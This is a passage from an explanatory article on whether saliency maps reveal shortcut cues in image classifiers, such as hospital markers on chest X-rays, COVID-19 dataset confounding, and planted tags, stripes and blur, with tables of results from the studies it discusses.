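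The researchers then trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, on pictures from one or both of these hospital systems. The table gives its AUC on new pictures:

| Training pictures | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai X-rays alone did significantly worse on each other's X-rays. Neither network did significantly worse on the Indiana X-rays, but only 39 of those were pneumonia cases, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

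The network trained on both hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled pictures, but within each system it did about as well as the network trained there alone. Recognising the hospital helps only when the test pictures come from more than one. A higher score on pooled pictures than within each system is therefore a warning sign that a network may be recognising the hospital, and checking for it doesn't require pictures from a third hospital. It isn't proof, because the network trained only on Mount Sinai pictures also did better on the pooled pictures than within either system, though it had no chance to learn which hospital had more pneumonia.

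A further experiment gives stronger evidence. Zech and his co-authors assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split between the two systems varied:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, both systems pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
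| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks did on the pooled X-rays, but they did not improve on the X-rays from Indiana. Their Indiana scores appeared to fall, but this is less certain because each score has a margin of error of about 0.09.

### Which network's map marked the token

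The study's heat maps, which highlight a metal letter in the corner, come from a separate network that the researchers trained to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, so they do not explain the pneumonia classifier. This separate network was correct for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.59% of those from Indiana.

The method was class activation mapping, a predecessor of Grad-CAM. It applies the network's own output weights at each cell of the last convolutional layer, which here is a 7 by 7 grid:

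Y_ij = Σ_k B_k · X_kij + B_0

X_kij is the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), and B_k is that feature map's weight in the score for a hospital system. If a network averages its feature maps before a linear output, Grad-CAM's weights are proportional to B_k. Summing the feature maps weighted by B_k therefore gives essentially the same saliency map as Grad-CAM before its final ReLU.

In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 cells each predicted "NIH" with at least 95% certainty. This may overstate how widely the information is spread, because a cell in a late layer also responds to parts of the picture far outside its own square. But it suggests that cropping out the letter would not prevent a model from identifying the hospital.

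The published maps give a different impression because the researchers subtracted each map's average. If three cells have values of 5, 5 and 8, subtracting the average of 6 leaves −1, −1 and 2, so only the third stands out. According to the caption, the maps show only the most influential regions, but a reader who sees a single highlighted letter may still think the network used nothing else.

The maps show that a letter on an X-ray can reveal the hospital, and the experiment with altered pneumonia rates shows that pneumonia classifiers benefit from knowing the hospital. The study did not directly test whether pneumonia classifiers use the letter, for example by removing it and checking whether the prediction changes.

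The researchers found another cue without using a saliency map. A network correctly separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays in all 6,254 cases, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers looked through the X-rays by hand and noticed that the emergency ones had inverted colours and distinctive text. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. A dataset collected at a single hospital can therefore still contain such cues.

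### COVID-19 pictures from separate sources

In 2020, many research groups trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in X-rays, although few pictures of the new disease existed. They often took the positive pictures from one source and the negative ones from another. Any systematic difference between the sources then predicts the label perfectly, which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) call worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The 2016 wolf experiment had the same problem, because every wolf was in snow and no husky was. Repairs such as Group DRO and DFR can't work here, because two of the four groups they need contain no pictures.

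DeGrave and his co-authors built one dataset like those in the published studies and a second that they expected to be better, because all its pictures came from the same region of Spain. They trained DenseNet-121 on each and tested it on both:

| | Dataset I | Dataset II |
|---|---|---|
| Source of COVID-19 pictures | journal figures and websites (408 X-rays) | several hospitals around Valencia (1,596 X-rays) |
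| Source of other pictures | NIH (112,120 X-rays) | one hospital in Valencia (96,270 X-rays) |
| AUC on new pictures from the same dataset | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| AUC on the other dataset | 0.76 | 0.70 |

(About a quarter of the 408 pictures did not show COVID-19 patients, so the confounding in Dataset I was nearly but not quite the worst case.)

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost between half and three fifths of their advantage over guessing. The researchers' computer science department reports that "accuracy was reduced by half" (Allen School, 2021), which is a different and larger loss.

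DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations. Simpler models had a similar gap. Networks trained on Dataset II also had one (0.973 against 0.74) when an X-ray was labeled positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

The near-perfect results were themselves suspicious. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 classifier on X-rays from a single institution and got an AUC of only 0.76 on held-out X-rays and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The patients and networks differ between the studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an AUC above 0.99 was too high to reflect the disease alone.

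### Expected gradients

To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers used expected gradients, a method introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019). It is Integrated Gradients averaged over many baseline images, so the result no longer depends on one arbitrary choice:

EG_i = E[(x_i − x′_i) · ∂S/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))]

E stands for the average over random draws. For each draw, a program picks a baseline x′ from a set of real pictures and a random number α between 0 and 1. It blends the baseline with the input picture in that proportion, computes the gradient at the blended picture, and multiplies it by the difference between the two original pictures.

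The two-input wolf classifier, S = 4·ReLU(s) − 4·ReLU(s − 0.5) + a, can serve as an example again. Take a wolf picture with snow brightness s = 0.9 and animal brightness a = 0.4, and four husky pictures as baselines:

| Baseline (ground, animal) | Snow | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.2, 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.3, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| average | 0.9 | 0 |

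The averages add up to 0.9, the difference between the wolf picture's score of 2.4 and the baselines' average score of 1.5. A single white baseline would have hidden white snow completely. Several baselines hide it completely only where all of them are white. Positive and negative contributions can still cancel, as they do for the animal here.

For the X-rays, the baselines were COVID-19-negative training pictures, so a map shows why the network scores a picture differently from a typical negative one. The map can mark an empty corner of the picture being explained if many negative pictures have a letter there, because x_i − x′_i is then nonzero.

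The claim by DeGrave and colleagues that such methods are "provably guaranteed" to give importance to important pixels is too strong. For the classifier min(s, a) in an earlier section, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline assigned no importance to the snow, although removing the snow would have reduced the score to zero.

Some of the maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted letters, arrows, the corners and edges of the image, the shoulders, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely use to assess COVID-19. Janizek told the Allen School that a handful of X-rays may make a system seem to behave well, and that the problems become clear only with many.

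The researchers also tested whether the maps identify pixels that affect the network's score. In 100 negative pictures, they replaced the 10% of pixels that had the largest attributions with the corresponding pixels of an average COVID-19 picture. This changed the score significantly more than replacing random pixels did. The maps therefore contain some information about the network, though a comparison with random pixels is a weak test.

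### Generated pairs and edited X-rays

A bright corner in a map could mean that the classifier responds to a letter, the style of the letter, the brightness of the border or how the patient was standing. To narrow this down, DeGrave and his co-authors used a CycleGAN. One of its generators, G, turns negative X-rays into images that look like positive ones, and another, F, does the reverse. Two other networks learn to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generators learn to make this harder. Another loss term keeps F(G(x)) close to x, so that the generators change only what is necessary.

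The generators changed the density of the lungs, as the disease does, but they also added or removed letters and altered the borders. Unlike the counterfactuals in CFKD, these pairs come from generators that never use the classifier, so they show how the two collections differ, whether or not the classifier relies on those differences. The researchers therefore ran the generated pictures through the classifiers, which usually predicted the new class. This shows that the changes together were usually enough to change the prediction, but not how much the letters contributed, because the lungs changed too.

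The researchers separated the effects of individual features by editing one at a time by hand. In one test, they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative picture. In another, they moved the shoulders in a negative picture into the top corners, where they usually appear in positive pictures. The probabilities below are calculated from the published log odds.

| Edit | Log odds of COVID-19 | Probability of COVID-19 |
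|---|---|---|
| positive picture with the negative picture's letter | 10.00 → 4.37 | 99.995% → 98.8% |
| negative picture with the positive picture's letter | −13.86 → −0.01 | 0.0001% → 49.8% |
| negative picture with shoulders moved up | −11.24 → −4.77 | 0.001% → 0.8% |

As a control, they repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. No random patch lowered the positive picture's score as much as the letter did. In each of the other two tests, only four patches had as large an effect as the real edit. Both pictures had a letter before and after the swap, so the network must respond to the kind of letter, not just its presence.

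These effects are large, but none of the three edits moved the probability past 50%, and the values describe individual pictures. They are good evidence that the network uses the letters and the shoulders, but weaker evidence of how often either determines a prediction. Only the maps suggest that the network also uses the diaphragm and the heart's outline.

### What the maps added to the drop in accuracy

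The drop in AUC on the other dataset already showed that something was wrong. The maps pointed to possible causes, which gave the researchers specific features to edit. Identifying these features also helps with fixing the problem, because someone who knew only about the letters might crop them out and leave the shoulders as a cue.

Testing on data from another source can also miss a cue that works in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues point out that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, with an AUC of at least 0.949 even on the other dataset. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance comes from genuine signs of COVID-19.

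Based on the paper's own data, beam direction and patient sex are a poor explanation for the performance that remained. For a yes-or-no cue, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between how often the cue appears in positive and negative pictures. In Dataset II, the beam entered from the front in 58.1% of the positive pictures and 4.7% of the negative ones, so this cue alone gives an AUC of 0.5 + (0.581 − 0.047)/2 = 0.77. In Dataset I, however, this view was less common in the COVID-19 collection (26.0%) than in the NIH pictures (40.0%), so a network that learned the association in one dataset would do worse on the other. Sex alone gives an AUC of only 0.54 in Dataset II. Other shared cues, such as the position of the shoulders, may still have contributed.

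Zech and colleagues describe a cue that would probably work at almost any hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which then appears in many X-rays of collapsed lungs. A classifier could learn to detect the tube. It might do well on data from other hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where patients haven't yet received a tube.

### When the map stays inside the lungs

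A saliency map for that classifier would be bright inside the chest, where a doctor would expect. Highlights outside the lungs are therefore a reason to suspect bias, but their absence doesn't rule bias out.

In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021), Bassi and Attux used one network to isolate the lungs and another to classify them. Their layer-wise relevance propagation maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, but a bias from the database remained.

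Some cues have no specific location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tests datasets with networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative pictures, the property is a possible cue. Sharpness and contrast were cues in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A difference in sharpness affects the whole picture, so a heat map may well be brightest on the lungs only because they contain a lot of detail.

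Even when a classifier uses signs of disease, its map may not show them accurately. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a 2022 benchmark by Saporta and colleagues, who tested how well seven saliency methods located the signs of ten conditions on chest X-rays. All seven did worse than radiologists. This is a good reason not to use the maps to show doctors where disease is. It is weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the classifier, because a correct map of a classifier that relied on a metal letter would also fail this test. DeGrave and colleagues similarly argue that when maps failed to locate disease in an earlier study, the fault may have been in the classifier rather than the maps.

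Checking the pictures before training avoids some of these difficulties. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents AutoQC, a free set of tools that gives developers statistics about a large collection and suggests which pictures to review by hand. The paper lists patient positioning and text annotations as typical shortcuts, and notes that more data doesn't necessarily help. DeGrave and Janizek recommend in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative pictures. If disease rates were also similar across hospitals, the letter on an X-ray would then reveal little about the diagnosis.

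## Planted tags, stripes and blur: can maps reveal a cue nobody suspects?

DeGrave and colleagues knew their COVID-19 networks had a fault because accuracy dropped on a second dataset, and the maps helped them identify it. An engineer with one finished classifier and pictures from a single collection has no such warning. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would help this engineer. They planted cues in training pictures, then examined the resulting networks from the position of someone who knows the cue and of someone who doesn't.

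### Networks with a confirmed fault

The researchers used X-rays of children's hands (sorted into five stages of growth), X-rays of knees (five grades of arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added one of three cues to the training pictures of a single class: a text tag with a hospital's initials, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background.

They then checked that the networks really relied on the cue. The check starts from pictures that lack the cue and that the network does not assign to the cue's class c. A program adds the cue to each of them, and the spurious score is the share that moves to class c:

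spurious score = P(prediction with the cue = c | prediction without the cue ≠ c)

If the tag is paired with "beagle" and adding it to 200 other pictures makes the network label 180 of them "beagle", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network biased if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. This is an intervention test, like pasting the source tag into the sports car picture, but it uses many pictures. It gives stronger evidence of the fault than the 2016 wolf experiment or its 2021 successor did.

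### Known cue, unknown cue, false alarm

The article compares maps in three ways:

- **Known cue.** The biased network's map of a picture with the cue is compared with a "correct" map that marks only the cue. High similarity is good.
- **Unknown cue.** The biased network's map of a picture without the cue is compared with a normal network's map of the same picture. High similarity is bad, because the biased network then looks normal.
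- **False alarm.** The two networks' maps of a picture with the cue are compared. High similarity is bad, because the normal network then seems to use the cue too. A variant compares the normal network's map with the correct map for the biased one.

The measure of similarity is SSIM (structural similarity), which is 1 for identical images. For a small window of two maps x and y it is

SSIM = (2μ_xμ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂))

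where μ is the mean brightness, σ² the variance, σ_xy the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The result for the whole map is the average over all windows. As a rule of thumb, the researchers read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

These are the results for dog breeds:

| Cue and comparison | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
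|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known cue | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Tag: unknown cue | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Tag: false alarm, against the correct map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Blur: known cue | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Blur: unknown cue | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

For the tag, the biased network's gradient maps are fairly close to the correct map (0.71), so someone who suspects the tag and looks at the map of a tagged picture can see the tag marked. But the normal network's maps are slightly closer still (0.76), even though that network ignores the tag. A bright tag in a map is therefore poor evidence on its own that the network uses the tag.

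The 0.76 does not by itself show that a map marks the tag. The correct map is black everywhere except on the tag, so a map that is dark nearly everywhere can score well without marking it. The share of a map's brightest pixels that fall inside the tag would have been a more direct measure.

The maps failed to reveal blur even when it was in the picture and the researchers knew about it. Their similarity to the correct map was 0.29 for dogs, 0.21 for hands and 0.13 for knees. The same problem could arise in ordinary photographs. If professionals photograph wolves through long lenses and owners photograph huskies with their phones, the wolf pictures will have blurred backgrounds, and a network could learn to rely on the blur instead of the snow.

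### What a similarity of 0.42 tells the user

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not indicate a tag or stripes when the user doesn't know about them. The figure of 0.42 doesn't support this by itself, because they define a high similarity as the worrying result and 0.42 is near the weak end of their scale. The biased network's maps of untagged dogs do differ from the normal network's.

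The conclusion is still plausible because the engineer has only one network's maps and nothing to compare them with. A map can differ a good deal from another network's without looking wrong. The figure does not measure this difficulty.

Even with a second network, she would need to know how much the maps of two normal networks differ. Training starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same clean pictures also produce different maps. If the similarity between those maps is also about 0.42, a score of 0.42 is no evidence of a tag, but if it is 0.9, the tag has changed the maps a lot. The researchers trained five networks for each condition, so they could have measured this, but they don't report it.

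Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, did make this comparison, with other networks and another measure of distance. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. For a suspect network, they calculated

A = (average distance from its map to the 12 normal maps) / (average distance among the normal maps)

If the normal networks' maps of a picture differ from each other by 0.2 on average and the suspect network's map differs from them by 0.3, A is 1.5. A method detects the suspect if the suspect's average A over 50 pictures is higher than that of every normal network.

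Four of the suspects were trained on pictures with a planted cue, the class number printed in the bottom right corner. The number appeared in 100%, 50%, 30% or 10% of the training pictures, depending on the network. Integrated Gradients detected all four networks, guided backpropagation two and Grad-CAM one. The plain gradient was not among the methods tested. The 50 pictures came from ImageNet and had no printed numbers, so the maps carried some trace of a cue that wasn't in the picture. Integrated Gradients missed all three networks trained without one of the classes, so it did not simply flag every network that was trained differently.

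The maps did better here than one would expect from the 0.42, but the result is of little use to the engineer. She would need a dozen normal networks, and if she had those, she could deploy one instead of the suspect. A high A also doesn't identify the fault. Integrated Gradients gave equally clear signals for networks trained on noisy pictures, which have no spurious cue. Denain and Steinhardt call their test easy because real networks differ in more than the random seed, and they note that a set of normal networks is not always available.

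They also tested whether the maps were more unusual for pictures with a printed number than for pictures without one. For Integrated Gradients, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.85 for the networks trained with numbers on 10% to 50% of the pictures, but 0.42, within the range of chance, for the network trained with numbers on every picture. Perhaps that network depended on the numbers so heavily that its maps of pictures without numbers were just as unusual.

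### Would people reject the biased network?

Similarity scores don't measure how people interpret the maps, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious cues.

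Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. TCAV, a concept method, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept for which the user supplies example pictures. The other method lists the training pictures with the most influence on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Uninformed, normal network | Uninformed, biased network | Informed, normal network | Informed, biased network |
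|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The researchers judge that uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the biased network with any of the explanations. A median of 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant neither recommended the network nor advised against it. Conclusive rejection is a reasonable standard for judging whether a faulty classifier would have reached users.

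SmoothGrad did have a modest effect, however. Without an explanation, uninformed participants rated both the biased and the normal network 4. With SmoothGrad, they rated the biased network 3, which is significantly lower, and still rated the normal one 4. The maps seem to have made people more doubtful of the biased network in particular. The lists of training pictures lowered both ratings to 3, which looks more like general distrust.

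Telling participants about possible cues did not help those with maps. Their median for the biased network was again 3, and this time the difference from the group without explanations was not significant. This fits poorly with the claim in the article's summary that explanations can identify a visible cue the user already knows about. Only informed participants with TCAV rejected the biased network. TCAV tests only the concepts someone supplies, so it can't help a person who has never thought of a tag.

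One-point differences may not mean much here. Informed participants who were given no explanations rated the biased network higher than the normal one (4 against 3), probably because of noise or a difference in the predictions they saw.

The maps did somewhat better in an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted whole backgrounds as the cue. In one experiment they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network then labelled 97% of pictures of empty skies and bamboo forests as the matching animal, which confirms that it relied on the background. All the gradient methods gave weight to the background.

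In the accompanying study, 54 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. With plain gradient maps and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for the biased network and 4 for a normal one. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants said that the biased network's maps did not highlight the part of the picture they had expected. Some still recommended it, and the researchers describe the participants as unsure. The ratings may have fallen further than in 2022 because a background is much larger than a tag. But every participant saw maps, so the study can't separate the effect of the maps from the effect of the predictions.

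### A reply: the maps contain more than people see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute the pessimistic conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing in their subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for unknown cues. They replace the person with a second classifier that predicts from a map whether it came from a biased or a normal network. The score is this classifier's accuracy on maps from networks not used in its training, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

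The idea comes from information theory. If half the maps come from biased networks, the lowest average loss that any such classifier can reach, in bits, is

lowest loss = 1 − D_JS

where D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart the two sets of maps are. It is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose the only difference is a bright corner that appears in 80% of the biased networks' maps and 20% of the normal ones. Then D_JS is 0.28 and the best accuracy is 80%. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy because the loss proved hard to estimate.

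For each cue, they trained 100 biased and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. The second classifier learned from the maps of 70 networks of each kind, and they tested it on maps from the other 30 of each. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole picture. The maps came from Integrated Gradients. The last two columns are for pictures without the cue from classes that the cue did not go with, where a person would have least reason to expect a trace of it:

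| Cue | Flat shapes, all pictures | 3D shapes, all pictures | Flat shapes, other classes without cue | 3D shapes, other classes without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 99.6% | 69% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 98.7% | 61% | 98.4% |

The maps of 3D shapes were therefore enough to identify the biased networks almost perfectly, even though the shapes had nothing to do with the cue. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would find no obvious sign of bias in these maps.

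They also show that SSIM is a poor measure. In a toy test, they compared ideal maps, which marked exactly what each network used, with maps of pure noise. The unknown-cue similarity was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, while their own score was 82% for the ideal maps and 51% for the noise. The formula suggests why unrelated noise can look so similar. For maps scaled from 0 to 1, with the usual c₂ of 0.0009, two unrelated patches with the same mean brightness have an SSIM of about 0.04 if each has a variance of 0.01. If the noise is fainter and the variance is 0.0001, the SSIM is about 0.82. Similarities such as 0.42 therefore depend partly on how a program scales the maps.

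This is a convincing criticism of the measure, but it does not answer the same question. The second classifier learned from the maps of 140 networks, each labeled by whether it relied on the cue to be detected, and half of them did. The engineer has no such collection, and to build one she would have to know the cue and plant it. The cue was unknown to the classifier only in that nobody told it where in the map to look. A test closer to her situation would train the second classifier on networks with the square and then use it on networks with the stripe.

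Adebayo and colleagues found that a person with one network usually doesn't notice the fault, while Cardozo and colleagues found that the maps often contain information about it. Both findings can be true, and Cardozo and colleagues accept this when they call for new techniques to extract the information.

### Pictures that lack the cue

The engineer's pictures may not contain the cue at all, for example because her hospital doesn't use tags. What a map can then show depends on the method, as the two-input wolf classifier illustrates:

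S = 4·ReLU(s) − 4·ReLU(s − 0.5) + a

A wolf with an animal brightness of a = 0.4 scores 0.8 on dark grass, where the ground brightness is s = 0.1, compared with 2.4 on snow, where s = 0.9.

| Method | Ground | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 4 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline with the same wolf in snow | −1.6 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients shows the loss of 1.6 only with a baseline that contains snow, and nobody would choose that baseline unless they already suspected snow. Grad-CAM can't show the missing snow, because a feature map that responds only to snow is zero everywhere in this picture and adds nothing to the heatmap, whatever its weight.

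The plain gradient does react, as it did to the missing white square in Birchfield's pictures, but the viewer sees only a bright patch of grass.

Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive demonstration from 2022, shows both outcomes with watermarks on cat pictures. It takes the brightest 0.5% of pixels in each squared-gradient map and counts how many lie where the watermark would be. When every cat picture in the training set had a watermark, most of these pixels lay in that area. This was generally true even for pictures without a watermark, though their maps were noisier and a few missed the area entirely.

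When only half the training cats had a watermark, the network mistook many unmarked cats for dogs, but very few of their maps highlighted the corner where the watermark would have been. The demonstration's conclusion is that saliency maps are "not very good at highlighting what's missing". Another explanation, given in a footnote, is that this network had also learned less about cats, so some of the errors may have had nothing to do with the watermark. In those cases a map with a dark corner would be correct.

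In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep but not those of cows. The trained network often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. For one of these sheep, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the animal, so a user might think the network had used the right part of the picture and just confused two similar animals.

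Their remedy is to map the training pictures instead, because the cue is certain to be there. They first look for the training pictures that matter most to the test picture, by comparing the derivatives of the two losses with respect to the network's weights θ:

influence = cos(∇_θ L(training picture), ∇_θ L(test picture))

A training step on the first picture also lowers the loss on the second if the two lists of derivatives point the same way, and raises it if they point in opposite directions. Differentiating the number that measures this agreement with respect to the training picture's pixels gives a map of the parts that matter. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training picture was a sheep with a red square, and the map highlighted the square.

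The comparison with Grad-CAM uses a single picture, but a second experiment is more systematic. Bacha and George put a coloured patch on a share of the training pictures of dogs, at 17 levels from 0% to 100%, and trained a small network at each level to tell dogs, ships and cars apart. They then added the patch to test pictures of ships. As the share of patched dog pictures rose, more of the brightest pixels in the training maps fell inside the patch. With this method, nobody has to suspect the patch beforehand, but someone still has to notice it in the map.

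### Which wolves and huskies to inspect

Adebayo and colleagues derive two rules for users of saliency maps. The inspected picture has to contain the suspected cue, and the map has to explain the class that the cue goes with. For snow, that means pictures with snow and maps of the wolf score:

| Picture | Prediction of a classifier that relies on snow | Can a map of the wolf score mark snow? |
|---|---|---|
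| wolf in snow | wolf | yes |
| husky without snow | husky | no |
| husky in snow | wolf (wrong) | yes |
| wolf without snow | husky (wrong) | no |

A collection in which all the wolves and none of the huskies have snow contains only the first two kinds of picture. Half of the maps, those for the huskies, can't mark snow because the pictures have none. The wolf maps can mark it, but nobody has a reason to look closely at them because the predictions are correct, and a sound classifier's map might mark the snow too.

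The husky in snow is the most useful picture, because the prediction is wrong and the snow that caused the error is visible. It may also expose the fault earlier than a wolf without snow. In the experiment with patches, as the patch grew more common among the training dogs, the classifier soon labelled ships with a patch as dogs, but it still recognised dogs without one until nearly all the training dogs had it. The students in the 2016 experiment saw both kinds of error, which they would not have seen in a biased collection of pictures.

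The rule about the class is easy to overlook because programs usually map the score of the predicted class. Suppose the wolf score is 4s + a and the husky score depends only on the animal. If a husky photo has so little snow that the classifier still labels it correctly, the program maps the husky score and the snow stays dark. To see the snow highlighted, the user has to request a map of the wolf score.

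Both rules assume that someone already suspects snow. Without a suspicion, the best option is to inspect many pictures, preferably from several sources and including some that the classifier got wrong. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC had a source tag, so a random sample of 14 would have a 95% chance of including at least one tag. For a cue that appears in 1% of the pictures, the same chance requires a sample of 299. Even if the sample includes the cue, the person inspecting it may not notice it.

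The viewer also has to recognise the cue as a fault. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that in the COVID-19 X-rays, the maps showed side markers in the same way as signs of disease in the lungs. Radiologists know that these metal letters are irrelevant to a diagnosis, but a viewer may take snow under a wolf for a sensible clue, since wolves do live in snowy places.

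Some misleading cues produce sensible-looking maps whichever method is used. One of the networks in the Google PAIR demonstration told cats from dogs by the colour of the animal, and its maps highlighted the face and body, as a good classifier's might. Recolouring the animals would have revealed the cue, but inspecting more pictures would not. Recent work often starts from a known cue for such reasons. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model Bias* (2026), for example, locates the regions behind several cues at once, but the auditor must name the attributes first.

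## Maps that mark what the model does not use

A wolf classifier that ignores snow can still have a saliency map that is bright on the snow. Someone who trusts the map would collect new pictures and retrain the network to fix a fault it doesn't have. The planted-tag experiments hinted at this problem, because networks that ignored the tag produced maps slightly closer to a map of the tag alone than networks that relied on it did. One possible cause is that a map depends more on the picture than on the network.

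### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this by erasing what a network had learned and checking whether its saliency maps changed.

In the first test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They started with the layer that computes the class scores, worked down towards the pixels and made a new map after each step. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, it took 17 steps to replace all the trained weights. Randomising a single layer and leaving the others trained gave similar results.

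In the second test, they shuffled the labels of training pictures of handwritten digits or clothes, then trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training pictures and can only guess the labels of new ones, so its maps can't show which strokes distinguish a 3 from other digits.

| Method | Maps after randomising the weights | Maps after training on shuffled labels |
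|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | changed | changed |
| Grad-CAM | changed | changed, with more scattered patches |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | signs changed, but the outline of the object remained | signs changed, but the digit remained visible |
| Guided backpropagation | hardly changed | changed, but still marked most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM maps also hardly changed when the weights were random. SmoothGrad changed substantially with shuffled labels.

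Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients keep the outline because both multiply by the picture. Suppose a snow pixel has the value 0.9 and a fur pixel 0.1. If their derivatives in the trained network are 0.5 and −0.8, the products are 0.45 and −0.08. If their derivatives in the random network are −0.7 and 0.6, the products are −0.63 and 0.06. Both signs have flipped, but the snow pixel is still by far the brighter one in a map of absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern using rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For these methods, the correlation fell to zero almost at once for signed maps but stayed high for absolute values.

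The result for Grad-CAM is less clear than it looks in the table. Grad-CAM maps of Inception stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation maps did, as measured by SSIM, the structural similarity score from the planted-tag experiments. The paper still lists Grad-CAM among the methods that pass.

### Why guided backpropagation resembles an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked very much like some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

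Even a single untrained filter can produce such a map. Suppose a row of six pixels crosses from dark trees to snow, with brightnesses 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. A filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 subtracts the left neighbour of each inner pixel from its right neighbour, giving 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 0. The score is the sum of these outputs after a ReLU is applied to each. Only the two middle outputs are positive, so the derivatives of the score with respect to the six pixels are 0, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 0. The map marks the edge of the snow, although the filter was never trained to recognise wolves.

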